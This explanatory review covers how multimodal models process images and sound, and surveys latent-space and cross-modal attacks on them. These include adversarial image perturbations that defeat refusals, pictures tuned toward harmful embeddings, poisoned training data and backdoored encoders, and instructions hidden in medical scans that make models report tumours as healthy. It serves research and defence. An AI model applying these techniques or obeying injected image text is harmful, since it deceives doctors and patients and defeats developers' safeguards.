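# Latent-space and cross-modal attacks on multimodal generative models, and the defences tried against them

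## How one model handles text, pictures and sound

A multimodal generative model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. Examples include chat assistants that answer questions about photographs, voice assistants, and generators that turn written descriptions into pictures or film clips. Developers try to keep these systems from producing certain material, such as instructions for causing serious harm, but some inputs get past their safeguards. Pictures and recordings can get past these safeguards in ways that text alone cannot, because of how a system built largely around language handles non-text input.

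### From a photo to an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) reads images and text and answers in text. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues built one largely from parts that others had already trained. Their image encoder has about 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Their language model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion parameters and previously could not process images. A connector of 50 million parameters links the two, and it is the only part they trained. To look inside the combined model, they used a photo of a dog standing on grass, with the question "What animal is this?"

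The software first cuts the photo, a grid of pixels, into square patches. An encoder is a network that turns an image, a sound or a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector or set of vectors it produces for an input is called the embedding, and the photo's embedding has one vector per patch. The image encoders described in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) use patches 16 pixels wide. At that size, a photo of 512 by 512 pixels yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The space in which a model's internal vectors lie is its latent space. Nearby points in this space tend to have similar meanings, so a patch of spaniel should be closer to a patch of terrier than to a patch of lawn.

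A tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a table supplies a vector for each. The patch vectors come from a different network with its own latent space, so the connector converts each one into a form the language model can process. The system then puts the converted patch vectors and the question's vectors in a single sequence, which the language model processes as if every item were a word. The model predicts the first token of an answer, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer, "A dog," is complete.

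Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, put the whole process into three lines, which in slightly simplified notation are:

z_i = E_i(x_i)

z = f(z_1, ..., z_n)

y = g(z)

Here x_1 is the photo and x_2 the question, E_1 and E_2 are their encoders, f combines the results, and g turns the combination into the answer y. In the dog example, f covers the connector and the lining-up, and g is the language model. In practice f and g overlap, because much of the combining happens inside the language model, whose attention mechanism lets the vector for "animal" draw on the vectors of the patches.

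Tests by Lee and colleagues suggest that a concept such as "dog" is already present in a picture's vectors when they reach the language model, which mostly translates it into its own vocabulary. A simple classifier applied to the connector's output told object from background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the language model's layers added at most 0.03. Lee and colleagues also used two methods to find the layer at which the dog patches match the word "dog". The older method, the logit lens, compares the vectors at each layer of the language model with the vectors for output words. With it, the patches matched "grass" at first and "dog" only from the middle layers, as if the language model did the recognising. With a method that also accounts for what the remaining layers will do to each vector, the patches matched "dog" from layer 12 of 78.

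Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared image vectors in 15 VLMs with the vectors that words have inside full sentences. By that measure, 68% of the image vectors had a recognisable meaning, averaged over models and layers, compared with 24% under the logit lens.

### How captions and photos come to lie close together

Many image encoders learn concepts through contrastive training, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N with every one of the batch's N captions. It then adjusts the encoders so that their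 outputs become more similar for the N true pairs and less similar for the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion false pairs per step.

"Together" and "apart" refer to cosine similarity, which measures how far two vectors point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The value ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Suppose a toy encoder with two-number vectors gives the dog photo the embedding (3, 4) and the caption "a dog on grass" the embedding (4, 3). Both have length 5, so their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. Compared with the same photo, a caption about a cat on a sofa, at (0, 5), scores 20/25 = 0.80, and one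 about a bank statement, at (4, −3), scores 0.

Training turns these scores into a loss, a number that it tries to make small. For one photo, the loss in *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) has this form:

loss = −log [ exp(s_true / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / τ) ]

Each s is the cosine similarity between the photo and one caption, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The temperature τ controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. At τ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value in training, the true caption in the toy example gets a share of 0.91 against the other two, and the loss is about 0.10. At τ = 1, its share would be only 0.45. A low temperature makes near misses such as the cat count for much more than the bank statement, so the encoders learn fine distinctions. The same calculation also runs from each caption to all the photos.

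The result is a shared latent space, in which a photo of a dog and the words "a dog" have nearby embeddings. Krojer and colleagues give a rough measure of how much this helps. They fitted connectors between three language models and three image encoders and had a model grade the resulting captions from 1 to 10. Systems with CLIP or the similarly trained SigLIP averaged 6.8, while those with DINOv2, which learned from images without any text, averaged 4.4. Even DINOv2 gave the language models some usable information.

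CLIP's shared space, however, differs from the language model's. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector inside GLM-5.2 and found a cosine similarity of 0.02 at the input, which means the two were almost at right angles. The similarity rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. A language model can therefore use a picture whose input vectors are far from those of any ordinary sentence.

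Early connectors were even simpler. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined CLIP to a language model with one matrix. They trained the matrix on 595,000 captioned images, then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. Most current VLMs update the image encoder along with the language model, though the 2026 result with GLM-5.2 shows that a small connector can still pass on a good deal of useful information from images. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, that system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them.

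### Sound, shared tokens and image generators

Sound can enter a model the same way a photo does. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an audio encoder that produces one vector for every 160 milliseconds, or 375 for a minute of speech. A component called the Thinker takes in these vectors alongside image and text vectors and writes text. A second component, the Talker, uses the Thinker's text and internal vectors to produce speech. Older voice assistants chained separate programs for transcription, text processing and speech synthesis, so the language model received only a transcript. In the newer design, it can also receive information about tone of voice and background noise.

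Another design has no separate encoder and connector when the language model runs, and instead turns every modality into tokens for one network. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) convert each square of 16 by 16 pixels into one entry from a fixed list of 131,072 image codes, and sound into 40 codes a second from a list of 4,096. They add these codes to the model's vocabulary alongside its words. A photo of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, which the network processes much as it processes text. The image tokenizer was trained only to reconstruct pixels, without captions, so the main network has to learn the link between pictures and their meaning. Apertus 1.5 answers only in text, but other models of this kind also generate pictures and sound. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), for example, describes decoders that turn predicted tokens back into pixels and sound waves.

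The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 takes an intermediate approach, using continuous vectors without a separate encoder. A single matrix multiplication converts raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into vectors, and a similar step converts 40-millisecond slices of sound. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave the model 1,000 speech recordings while varying the text and picture that came with each. These changes barely affected the speech vectors through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers. The early layers had in effect become an encoder, processing each modality on its own before mixing it with the rest.

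Image generators mostly follow a third plan. A diffusion model makes an image or video by removing noise step by step, guided by an embedding of the prompt. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this affordable by working on a compressed version of the picture. Their training procedure compresses a picture into a latent z, adds random noise ε to get z_t, and asks the network to predict the noise from z_t, the step number t and the prompt embedding e. The loss is the average of

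‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, e)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To generate, the system starts from pure noise, subtracts the predicted noise over many steps, and decompresses what remains into pixels.

Current generators follow the same design with larger components. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator that takes its prompt embedding from Qwen3-VL, a complete vision-language model that stays fixed while the generator trains. The generator compresses each side of the picture 16-fold and keeps 64 numbers per position, which reduces an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from about 3.1 million numbers to 262,144. It therefore uses two latent spaces, one for the compressed picture and one for the meaning of the prompt. The denoising network receives the prompt only as an embedding from the text encoder.

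### Where safety behaviour comes from

This architecture has no built-in way to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so developers add one afterwards, mainly through further training and filters around the model.

Refusal training gives the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, without adding a separate rule for the system to consult. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the language model on example conversations, including harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also remove material from the training data. The Gemma Team reports using both data filtering and later training to support its policies against harmful content, including sexual content involving children, dangerous instructions, hate speech and harassment.

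A tendency of this kind depends on the vectors that reach the language model as well as on its parameters. Lee and colleagues encountered a harmless example when they trained their connector on answers without written reasoning. GLM-5.2 then largely stopped reasoning before it answered, although none of its own parameters had changed. Further connector training restored the reasoning. This case involved reasoning rather than refusal, but it shows that image vectors alone can suppress a trained habit.

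Filters run outside the model. An input filter checks a request before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the result before the user gets it. Either may be a list of banned words or a guard model, which is a separate classifier trained for the job. Diffusion models rely heavily on filters because an image generator alone cannot refuse a request in words. Cleaning the training data also helps. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers remove sexual and other inappropriate images in the first stage of data preparation.

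### Jailbreaks, access and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) states the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem: find inputs x that maximise the harmfulness of the output M(x) while keeping the visible toxicity of x below a threshold ε. The threshold represents the input filter. Defence is difficult because a request may look harmless, so defenders have to judge it by its effect.

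How an attacker can search for such an input depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. This lets them compute an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input designed to alter the result. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two and often means having the encoder but not the rest of the model. This is realistic because developers reuse encoders. The one in the dog example came from Kimi K2.6, whose parameters are public. Jain and colleagues sorted 65 published studies by access and counted 36 black-box, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 that mixed levels. Of the 65 studies, 58 involved images or video and only 9 involved audio, so there is much less evidence about attacks through sound.

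Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test requests, judged to have succeeded. These two rates can differ widely. If a tester tries 100 harmful requests ten times each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 40 requests, the rate is 5% per attempt and 40% per request.

A judge must also decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, but with thousands of outputs to grade it is often another language model, and its mistakes affect the reported attack success rate (ASR). If a judge mistakes one refusal in ten for a success, an attack that never works will have a reported ASR of 10%. Researchers can check a judge against people, as Krojer and colleagues did for a task unrelated to safety, deciding whether a description fitted a patch of an image. Over 1,020 cases, their model judge and the human graders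 reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Krojer and colleagues considered this substantial, though the model and the people still differed on a fair number of cases.

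## What counts as a latent-space attack or a cross-modal attack

The term "latent-space attack" describes how the attacker finds an input, while "cross-modal attack" describes which part of the input carries the message. An attack can be both, only one, or neither.

In a latent-space attack, the attacker computes an input that moves a model's internal vectors to a chosen place or in a chosen direction. Let h(x) be the vector that the model produces at some layer for the input x, and let δ be a change to that input. The attacker looks for a δ that either

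- brings h(x + δ) as close as possible to a target vector t, or
- makes h(x + δ) · d as large as possible, for a chosen direction d.

If the change must go unnoticed, the attacker also keeps its size ‖δ‖ below a limit ε. In their 2024 survey of jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues give the first version, for an attacker who has only the encoder E, as maximising cos(E(x_adv), E(x_mal)), where x_adv is the attacker's input and x_mal is an openly harmful one. In the earlier toy example, the dog photo had the embedding (3, 4). A perturbation that moved it to (5, 0) would make it match "a dog on grass" and the bank-statement caption equally well, at 0.80 each, while a person would still see only a dog.

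The definition needs the word "computes" because every input changes a model's vectors. Someone who persuades a chatbot with a clever story changes them too, but without aiming for a particular point in latent space.

The effect of a cross-modal attack depends on carrying meaning in a modality other than text, or on dividing the message between modalities. Sending a picture along with text is not enough, because most questions to a VLM include both. A simple check is to remove the picture or recording and read what remains. If the full harmful request is still there, the attack is not cross-modal.

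### Four test cases

Suppose a user types a harmful request and attaches a photo with a faint perturbation, and the model answers where it would normally refuse. This is a latent-space attack if the attacker computed the perturbation to push the model's vectors away from refusal. It is not a cross-modal attack, because the request is complete without the photo. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method from Song and colleagues (2025). They fitted a simple classifier to the vectors in which picture and text combine, to estimate where the model's safety decision changes, and then moved the vectors towards the decision they wanted.

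Other perturbed images fit the definition less neatly. Liu and colleagues describe a group of attacks that choose pixels to minimise

−Σ log p(y_i | x_adv)

where the y_i are the tokens of a reply that the attacker wants. The goal here is an output, and the internal vectors can move wherever they must to produce it. On a strict reading the attacker has chosen no place in latent space. But the calculation runs back from the reply through those vectors to the pixels, and the direction it finds is whichever one makes the harmful reply likelier. It seems reasonable to call this a latent-space attack in a looser sense.

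The second case is a harmful request written inside a picture, with typed text that only asks the model to respond to the picture. The attack is cross-modal because all the harmful content is in the picture. It is not a latent-space attack because the attacker only has to put words on an image, without calculating anything.

In the third case, the attacker adjusts a harmless-looking picture until its embedding lies near that of a harmful object, then adds a bland question about "the item shown". This is both a latent-space and a cross-modal attack. It also shows that the picture's meaning has to be judged by how the model interprets it, since a person looking at the picture would not find anything harmful.

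A jailbreak that relies on role-play in ordinary text is neither a latent-space attack nor a cross-modal one. But a latent-space attack can use text alone. Liu and colleagues list five attacks that work through an encoder, and three of them alter written prompts for image generators so that the prompt's embedding moves closer to that of forbidden content.

### What the attacker wants

Attacks can also be classified by aim, and Jain and colleagues distinguish four. An integrity attack makes a model misperceive its input, for example so that it describes a dog as a bank statement. A safety attack is a jailbreak. A control attack makes the model follow someone other than its user or developer. A training attack corrupts the model before anyone uses it. One technique can serve several aims. A perturbed image could cause a wrong caption, bypass a refusal, or make an assistant open the user's calendar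 without being asked.

Training attacks work by poisoning, which means adding misleading examples to the training data. Often the purpose is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model behave normally until a trigger appears. *Shadowcast* (2024) used image-text pairs with no visible tampering. BadVision (2025) put the backdoor in an image encoder, so every VLM built on that encoder inherited it. In another 2025 attack, the model misbehaved whenever a conversation turned to a chosen subject, so the attacker needed no special trigger. Training attacks can also be latent-space or cross-modal. BadVision is a latent-space attack because it trains the encoder to map triggered images to a chosen representation. An older "dual-key" backdoor is cross-modal because it needs one trigger in the picture and another in the text. Unlike other attacks, training attacks require access to the training data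 or a shared component.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

Control attacks usually take the form of prompt injection, which many people confuse with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) distinguishes the two by where the instructions come from. Injected instructions arrive through outside material such as web pages, files and tool descriptions, while a jailbreak comes from the user. Its taxonomy lists 47 kinds of prompt injection, eight of them multimodal.

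Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They collected images from 18 patients, each showing a conspicuous tumour confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. The set had three images of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanoma, endoscopy, and stained tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template, then added an instruction to report the organ as healthy in one of three places: the typed prompt, the image itself, or another image shown just before it. Some instructions inside images were large and clear, while others were tiny or almost the same colour as the background.

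Each model received 18 unaltered and 54 altered inputs, three times each. A physician graded every answer and did not count it as harmful if the model refused to give false information or said it had ignored the tumour as instructed. The study reports 594 attacks in all. It excluded a fifth model, Gemini 1.5, because the model's safeguards blocked the radiology images.

| Model | Tumours missed, unaltered input | Tumours missed, with injection | Reported attack success rate |
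|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The last column shows the attack success rate, which Clusmann and colleagues define, unusually, as the rise in the miss rate under attack. Their figure for Claude 3 Opus is two points lower than the difference between its two miss rates. The definition is sensible because it excludes tumours that a model would have missed anyway. But it also makes Reka Core, which missed 92% of tumours under attack, look less vulnerable than GPT-4o, which missed 89%.

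None of these models had to produce forbidden content for the attack to work. "The liver looks healthy" is an acceptable sentence, and true of most livers, so a filter for dangerous content would not flag it. Only someone who compared the answer with the scan could spot the error. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the output, whereas here the user is a doctor who wants a correct description, and the attacker is a third party who altered the image or the prompt on its way to the model.

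The image also plays a different role here than in the second test case. Except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the instruction did harm in almost every case whether it was typed or written in the image, so the other models were not especially vulnerable to text in images. The image mattered because it can give an attacker access. Hospitals often receive scans from outside practices, and someone who can alter a scan may have no other way to reach the conversation. The attack is therefore cross-modal only when the instruction is in the image.

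In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributes prompt injection to how language models work. A language model only predicts the next token from everything before it, with no built-in boundary between instructions and material to be examined, whereas a database can keep commands separate from data. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should limit the damage it can do. The same reasoning applies to images, because a VLM puts image vectors and word vectors in a single sequence.

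As a simple countermeasure, Clusmann and colleagues added a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards, which cut successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Neither the reminder nor a second copy of the model that checked the first one's answer significantly helped the other three models.

Eighteen images are a small sample, and the four models date from 2024, but newer models are also vulnerable. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four VLMs, most from 2025, on 100 surgical video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge. With misleading text on screen throughout a clip, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (the most resistant model), from 0.65 to 0.24 for GPT-o4-mini-high, and from 0.70 to 0.16 for Qwen 2.5-VL. When the text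 appeared only early in the clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 0.71.

Zhang and colleagues also had the models assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before judging whether there was bleeding. Under attack, these intermediate answers were wrong too, so they infer that the injected text disrupts perception itself. They may be right, but the false text could also lead a model to write intermediate answers that match it, without disrupting perception. In that case, this would be only a control attack, not an integrity attack as well.

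### Two ways of sorting the field

Liu and colleagues sort jailbreaks by the level at which the attacker works. At the input level, the attacker only rewrites or redesigns the input. At the output level, the attacker also uses the model's answers to improve the next attempt. Both need only black-box access, while encoder-level attacks need grey-box access and generator-level attacks need white-box access. The table shows where the four test cases and the medical images would fall in this scheme and under the four aims that Jain and colleagues list.

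| Attack | Latent-space | Cross-modal | Level | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed photo with a typed harmful request | Yes | No | Generator | Safety |
| Harmful request written in a picture | No | Yes | Input | Safety |
| Picture tuned to a harmful concept, with a bland question | Yes | Yes | Encoder | Safety, through integrity |
| Role-play in text | No | No | Input | Safety |
| Instruction hidden in a medical image | No | Yes | Input | Control |

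The levels show what an attacker must have, so they are more useful for judging how realistic an attack is than for judging who gets hurt. Liu and colleagues count planting text in web pages to mislead an AI agent as an input-level jailbreak, while Jain and colleagues' scheme would class it as control. The four aims suit that case better, but the tuned picture is hard to place under just one of them. Jain and colleagues discuss *Jailbreak in Pieces*, the 2023 work that introduced the tuned picture, under integrity and then list it under safety. Both labels fit, since the attack makes the model misread a picture in order to get past its refusals.

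A third scheme, from Li and colleagues, classifies attacks by whether the failure starts in one modality, in embeddings that no longer line up, or in the step that combines them. It comes closest to the two definitions, but its classes also overlap. *Jailbreak in Pieces* appears in the first and second classes, and FigStep, which puts written requests in pictures, appears in the first and third.

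Researchers have studied some kinds of attack more than others. Liu and colleagues' table of attacks has 45 entries: 15 at the input level, 5 at the encoder, 13 at the generator and 12 at the output. Only two use sound. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterised, 20 concern integrity, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 training, with one work counted under both safety and training.

The imbalance between modalities in that survey, 58 works with images or video against 9 with audio, is greater than it looks. Four of the nine audio works also use images, and two others date from 2017 and 2018 and attacked speech recognition systems, before today's assistants existed. Only three studies use sound alone to attack language models that can process audio. Video is also scarce, with four works. Jain and colleagues take the imbalance as a sign of uneven research and do not infer that sound is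 safer. They also left out work without peer review, where new attacks tend to appear first. An average success rate across "multimodal" attacks would therefore mostly describe still images, and three studies are too few to establish whether speech or images pose the greater risk.

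## Small changes to an image that move the model's internal representation

Much of the research on attacks through still images relies on adversarial perturbations. Computing one means solving an optimisation problem with a limit on the size of the change:

minimise L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image and δ is the change. L is a number that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, so ε limits the change to each pixel separately. A common choice is ε = 16/255, about 6% of the range from black to full brightness.

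The limit matters most when someone other than the attacker will see the picture, as with the altered medical scans. A user attempting a jailbreak can attach a picture that looks like static, so some studies drop the limit.

Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that does harm:

Δ_min = the smallest Δ for which M(x + Δ, T) ≤ 0.5

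M is the probability, according to a classifier, that the model's reply to the picture and the prompt T is not toxic. The method estimates a lower bound on Δ_min from the model's replies to many generated variants of the picture. It does not rely on any particular attack, because a better attack might succeed where one failed. The bound is guaranteed only as the number of variants goes to infinity, and errors by the classifier can make it wrong. By this measure, most of the VLMs tested, which date from 2023, were less robust than the same language models without vision.

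### Why tiny changes add up

A linear score shows how changes too small to notice can have a large effect. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Take the score

s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + ... + w_n x_n

where every weight w has size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and change each pixel value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 to the score, and together they shift it by 150,528 × 0.00001, or about 1.5. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is then √150,528 × 0.00001, or about 0.004.

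Suppose a model answered whenever s was above 0, and a photo with a harmful request scored −1. The coordinated changes would raise the score to 0.5, so the model would answer. Random noise of the same strength would leave the score almost exactly at −1, which is why grain from a cheap camera has so little effect. Larger pictures help the attacker because, with weights of the same size, doubling each side quadruples the coordinated shift from about 1.5 to about 6, but only doubles the random one.

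For small enough changes to the image, a real model behaves almost linearly, with the gradient taking the place of the weights. The gradient gives the rate at which L would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. The attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers L, then computes the gradient again, because the model responds differently to the new image. If a pixel has changed by more than ε, the attacker moves it back to that limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, and researchers used it on image classifiers long before VLMs existed.

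Gradients are harder to use for searching text than images. An attacker can raise a pixel value from 120 to 121 but cannot adjust the word "dog" in such small steps. Following the gradient may lead to a vector that matches no word, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the results.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared image and text searches on MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 places in that model's input sequence. There are about 10^362,507 possible pictures of that size, but only 10^128 possible texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. This count exaggerates the difference, since many of the pictures are nearly identical. But with the same objective, the text search also took about 12 times as much computation and still ended further from its goal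 than an image search that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255. Qi and colleagues warned that better text methods might narrow the gap.

### Aiming at the model's reply

For that experiment, Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general. With white-box access to MiniGPT-4, they computed a picture only to make those sentences as likely as possible. They then paired the picture with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to each, and judged the replies by hand. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the harmful content.

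| Kind of request | Ordinary picture | Perturbed, up to 16/255 | Perturbed, no limit | Optimised text instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The effect was surprisingly broad. None of the 66 sentences gave instructions for a crime, yet the picture made the model more likely to provide them. An image that works for many requests is called universal. Qi and colleagues explain the breadth by analogy with prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by optimising vectors at the start of its input while leaving its parameters unchanged. On this account, the picture acted like those vectors and put the model into a generally harmful mode, and the 66 sentences served as examples of that mode.

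MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation or help with violence when it saw an ordinary picture (first column), which weakens the result somewhat. For disinformation, the limited perturbation therefore added only ten points. Qi and colleagues got a clearer result from a model with stronger safety training, a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat. They measured how often it continued 1,225 provocative text openings with something toxic, and the most effective of several perturbed pictures raised the rate from 9.2% to 52.3%. However, that measure counts offensive language, a much milder harm than usable instructions for a crime.

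In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether safety training holds against the worst input an attacker can find. Their white-box attacks on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter made the models produce chosen toxic phrases in 100% of cases. The attacks targeted only the first few words of the reply, because a model that starts a harmful reply tends to continue it. LLaVA needed the smallest changes to the image. Carlini and colleagues describe it as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average distortions they report differ by a factor of only three to five.

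The test for harm was a crude program that looked for the chosen words anywhere in the reply. In the text-only experiments, it counted as harmful one reply in which the model swore and then said it was joking. But the comparison with text attacks is still informative. The better of two text attacks, which could use up to 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA.

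That low figure could mean either that Vicuna resisted text attacks or that the attacks were poor. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, an older and easier target, by trying huge numbers of inputs until they found one that produced a rare output, so every case had a solution. The better attack solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The failure of these attacks was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. The researchers conjectured that stronger text attacks would break models like it.

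### What later tests found

Later results support the conjecture, at least for small open models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, compared the image attack from Qi and colleagues with GCG, a 2023 text attack that adds an optimised string of tokens after the request. They built each attack on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others, with white-box access and GPT-4 as the judge. The text attack succeeded more often on both models: 75% against 46% for the image attack on LLaVA-7B, and 77% against 66% on MiniGPT-v2. Images may still be easier to search than text.

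Wang and colleagues also scored the same replies by a looser rule, which counted every reply as a success unless it was a refusal or irrelevant. This raised the image's success rate on MiniGPT-v2 from 66% to 90%, but about a quarter of the successes under this rule were replies that did not do what the request asked.

Qi and colleagues' method did much worse on a newer model. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated it on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from 2024, and compared it with their own universal image. Both attacks had white-box access, and a language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. The table shows success rates on three sets of harmful requests.

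| Test set | No attack | Image by the 2023 method | Newer image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 18.4% | 1.0% | 81.6% |
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 0.4% | 72.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 26.2% | 5.4% | 57.3% |

On two of the sets, the older image made Qwen2-VL less likely to comply than no attack did. The image was tuned to bring out insults, which may have pulled the replies away from the question. The drop should not be credited to Qwen2-VL's safety training, because the newer image got the same model to comply. The newer method's objective rewards replies with the right meaning, whereas the older method required exact words.

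The newer attack also rewords the request, so some of its success could come from the text. Cui and colleagues checked this by removing the image. On Qwen2-VL, the SafeBench success rate fell from 81.6% to 15.9%, so most of the attack's success depended on the image. The image did not help on LLaVA-v1.6, which fulfilled 80% of the SafeBench requests with no attack, 92% with the rewording alone, and 88% with both the rewording and the image. When a model complies this often without an attack, its attack success rate means very little unless the baseline is reported too.

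Successful replies also vary in quality. On AdvBench, the judge accepted 72.7% of Qwen2-VL's replies, but a second grading method, which rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, gave them an average of 0.45 out of 1.

*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) describes an entry to a 2025 jailbreak competition that likewise combined an optimised image with disguised wording. In tests with white-box access and 350 harmful prompts, the attack got past the refusals of Qwen-VL-7B 91.6% of the time and those of InternVL-2-7B 98.9% of the time. In separate tests, optimisation alone succeeded 72.8% of the time and disguised wording alone 64.6%. The disguised wording needed no access to the model's internals, so only part of the combined attack's success depended on white-box access.

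These results reveal little about what happens inside a model when an image attack works. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) offer one explanation in *Seeing No Evil*. As a VLM writes each token, it attends to earlier parts of the sequence, including the developer's instructions and the markers that divide the conversation into turns. They argue that safe behaviour depends on the model attending to this material throughout its reply. In a standard attack, the change that makes a harmful reply likelier often conflicts with the model's tendency to attend to its instructions. They found that the cosine similarity between the gradients for these two effects was below −0.5, a strong conflict, in 20% of steps.

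They therefore gave the attack a second aim of shifting attention from the instructions to the picture. Success on Qwen-VL rose from 68.8% to 94.4%, and from 45.7% to 59.0% with the perturbation limited to 8/255. In successful attacks, attention to the instructions fell by 80%. That fall is weak evidence for their explanation, since they designed the attack to cause it. The higher success rate is better evidence, because shifting attention should not have helped if attention to the instructions were irrelevant to safety. But Qwen-VL dates from 2023, and a newer model may depend less on repeatedly attending to its instructions.

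### Aiming at a point in embedding space

An attacker with grey-box access can ignore the model's reply and use only the image encoder to alter an image so that its embedding moves close to a chosen target.

*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) used this approach to give harmless-looking pictures the meaning of something forbidden, as in the third test case, and paired these pictures with vague questions. It tried four kinds of target: a text description, an image of written words, an image of an object, and an image with both words and object.

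The experiment covered eight categories of forbidden content and 6,400 queries to two VLMs, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. Three people judged the replies without seeing the inputs and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). Pictures aimed at the combined words and object succeeded 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Pictures aimed at a text description succeeded less than 1% of the time on both, which also shows that the vague questions did not produce harmful replies by themselves.

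Shayegani and colleagues attribute the failure of text targets to the modality gap, the separation between the regions that photos and texts occupy in CLIP's shared latent space. Moving an image's embedding into the text region makes it unlike that of any real photo, and the language model may not be able to process it correctly.

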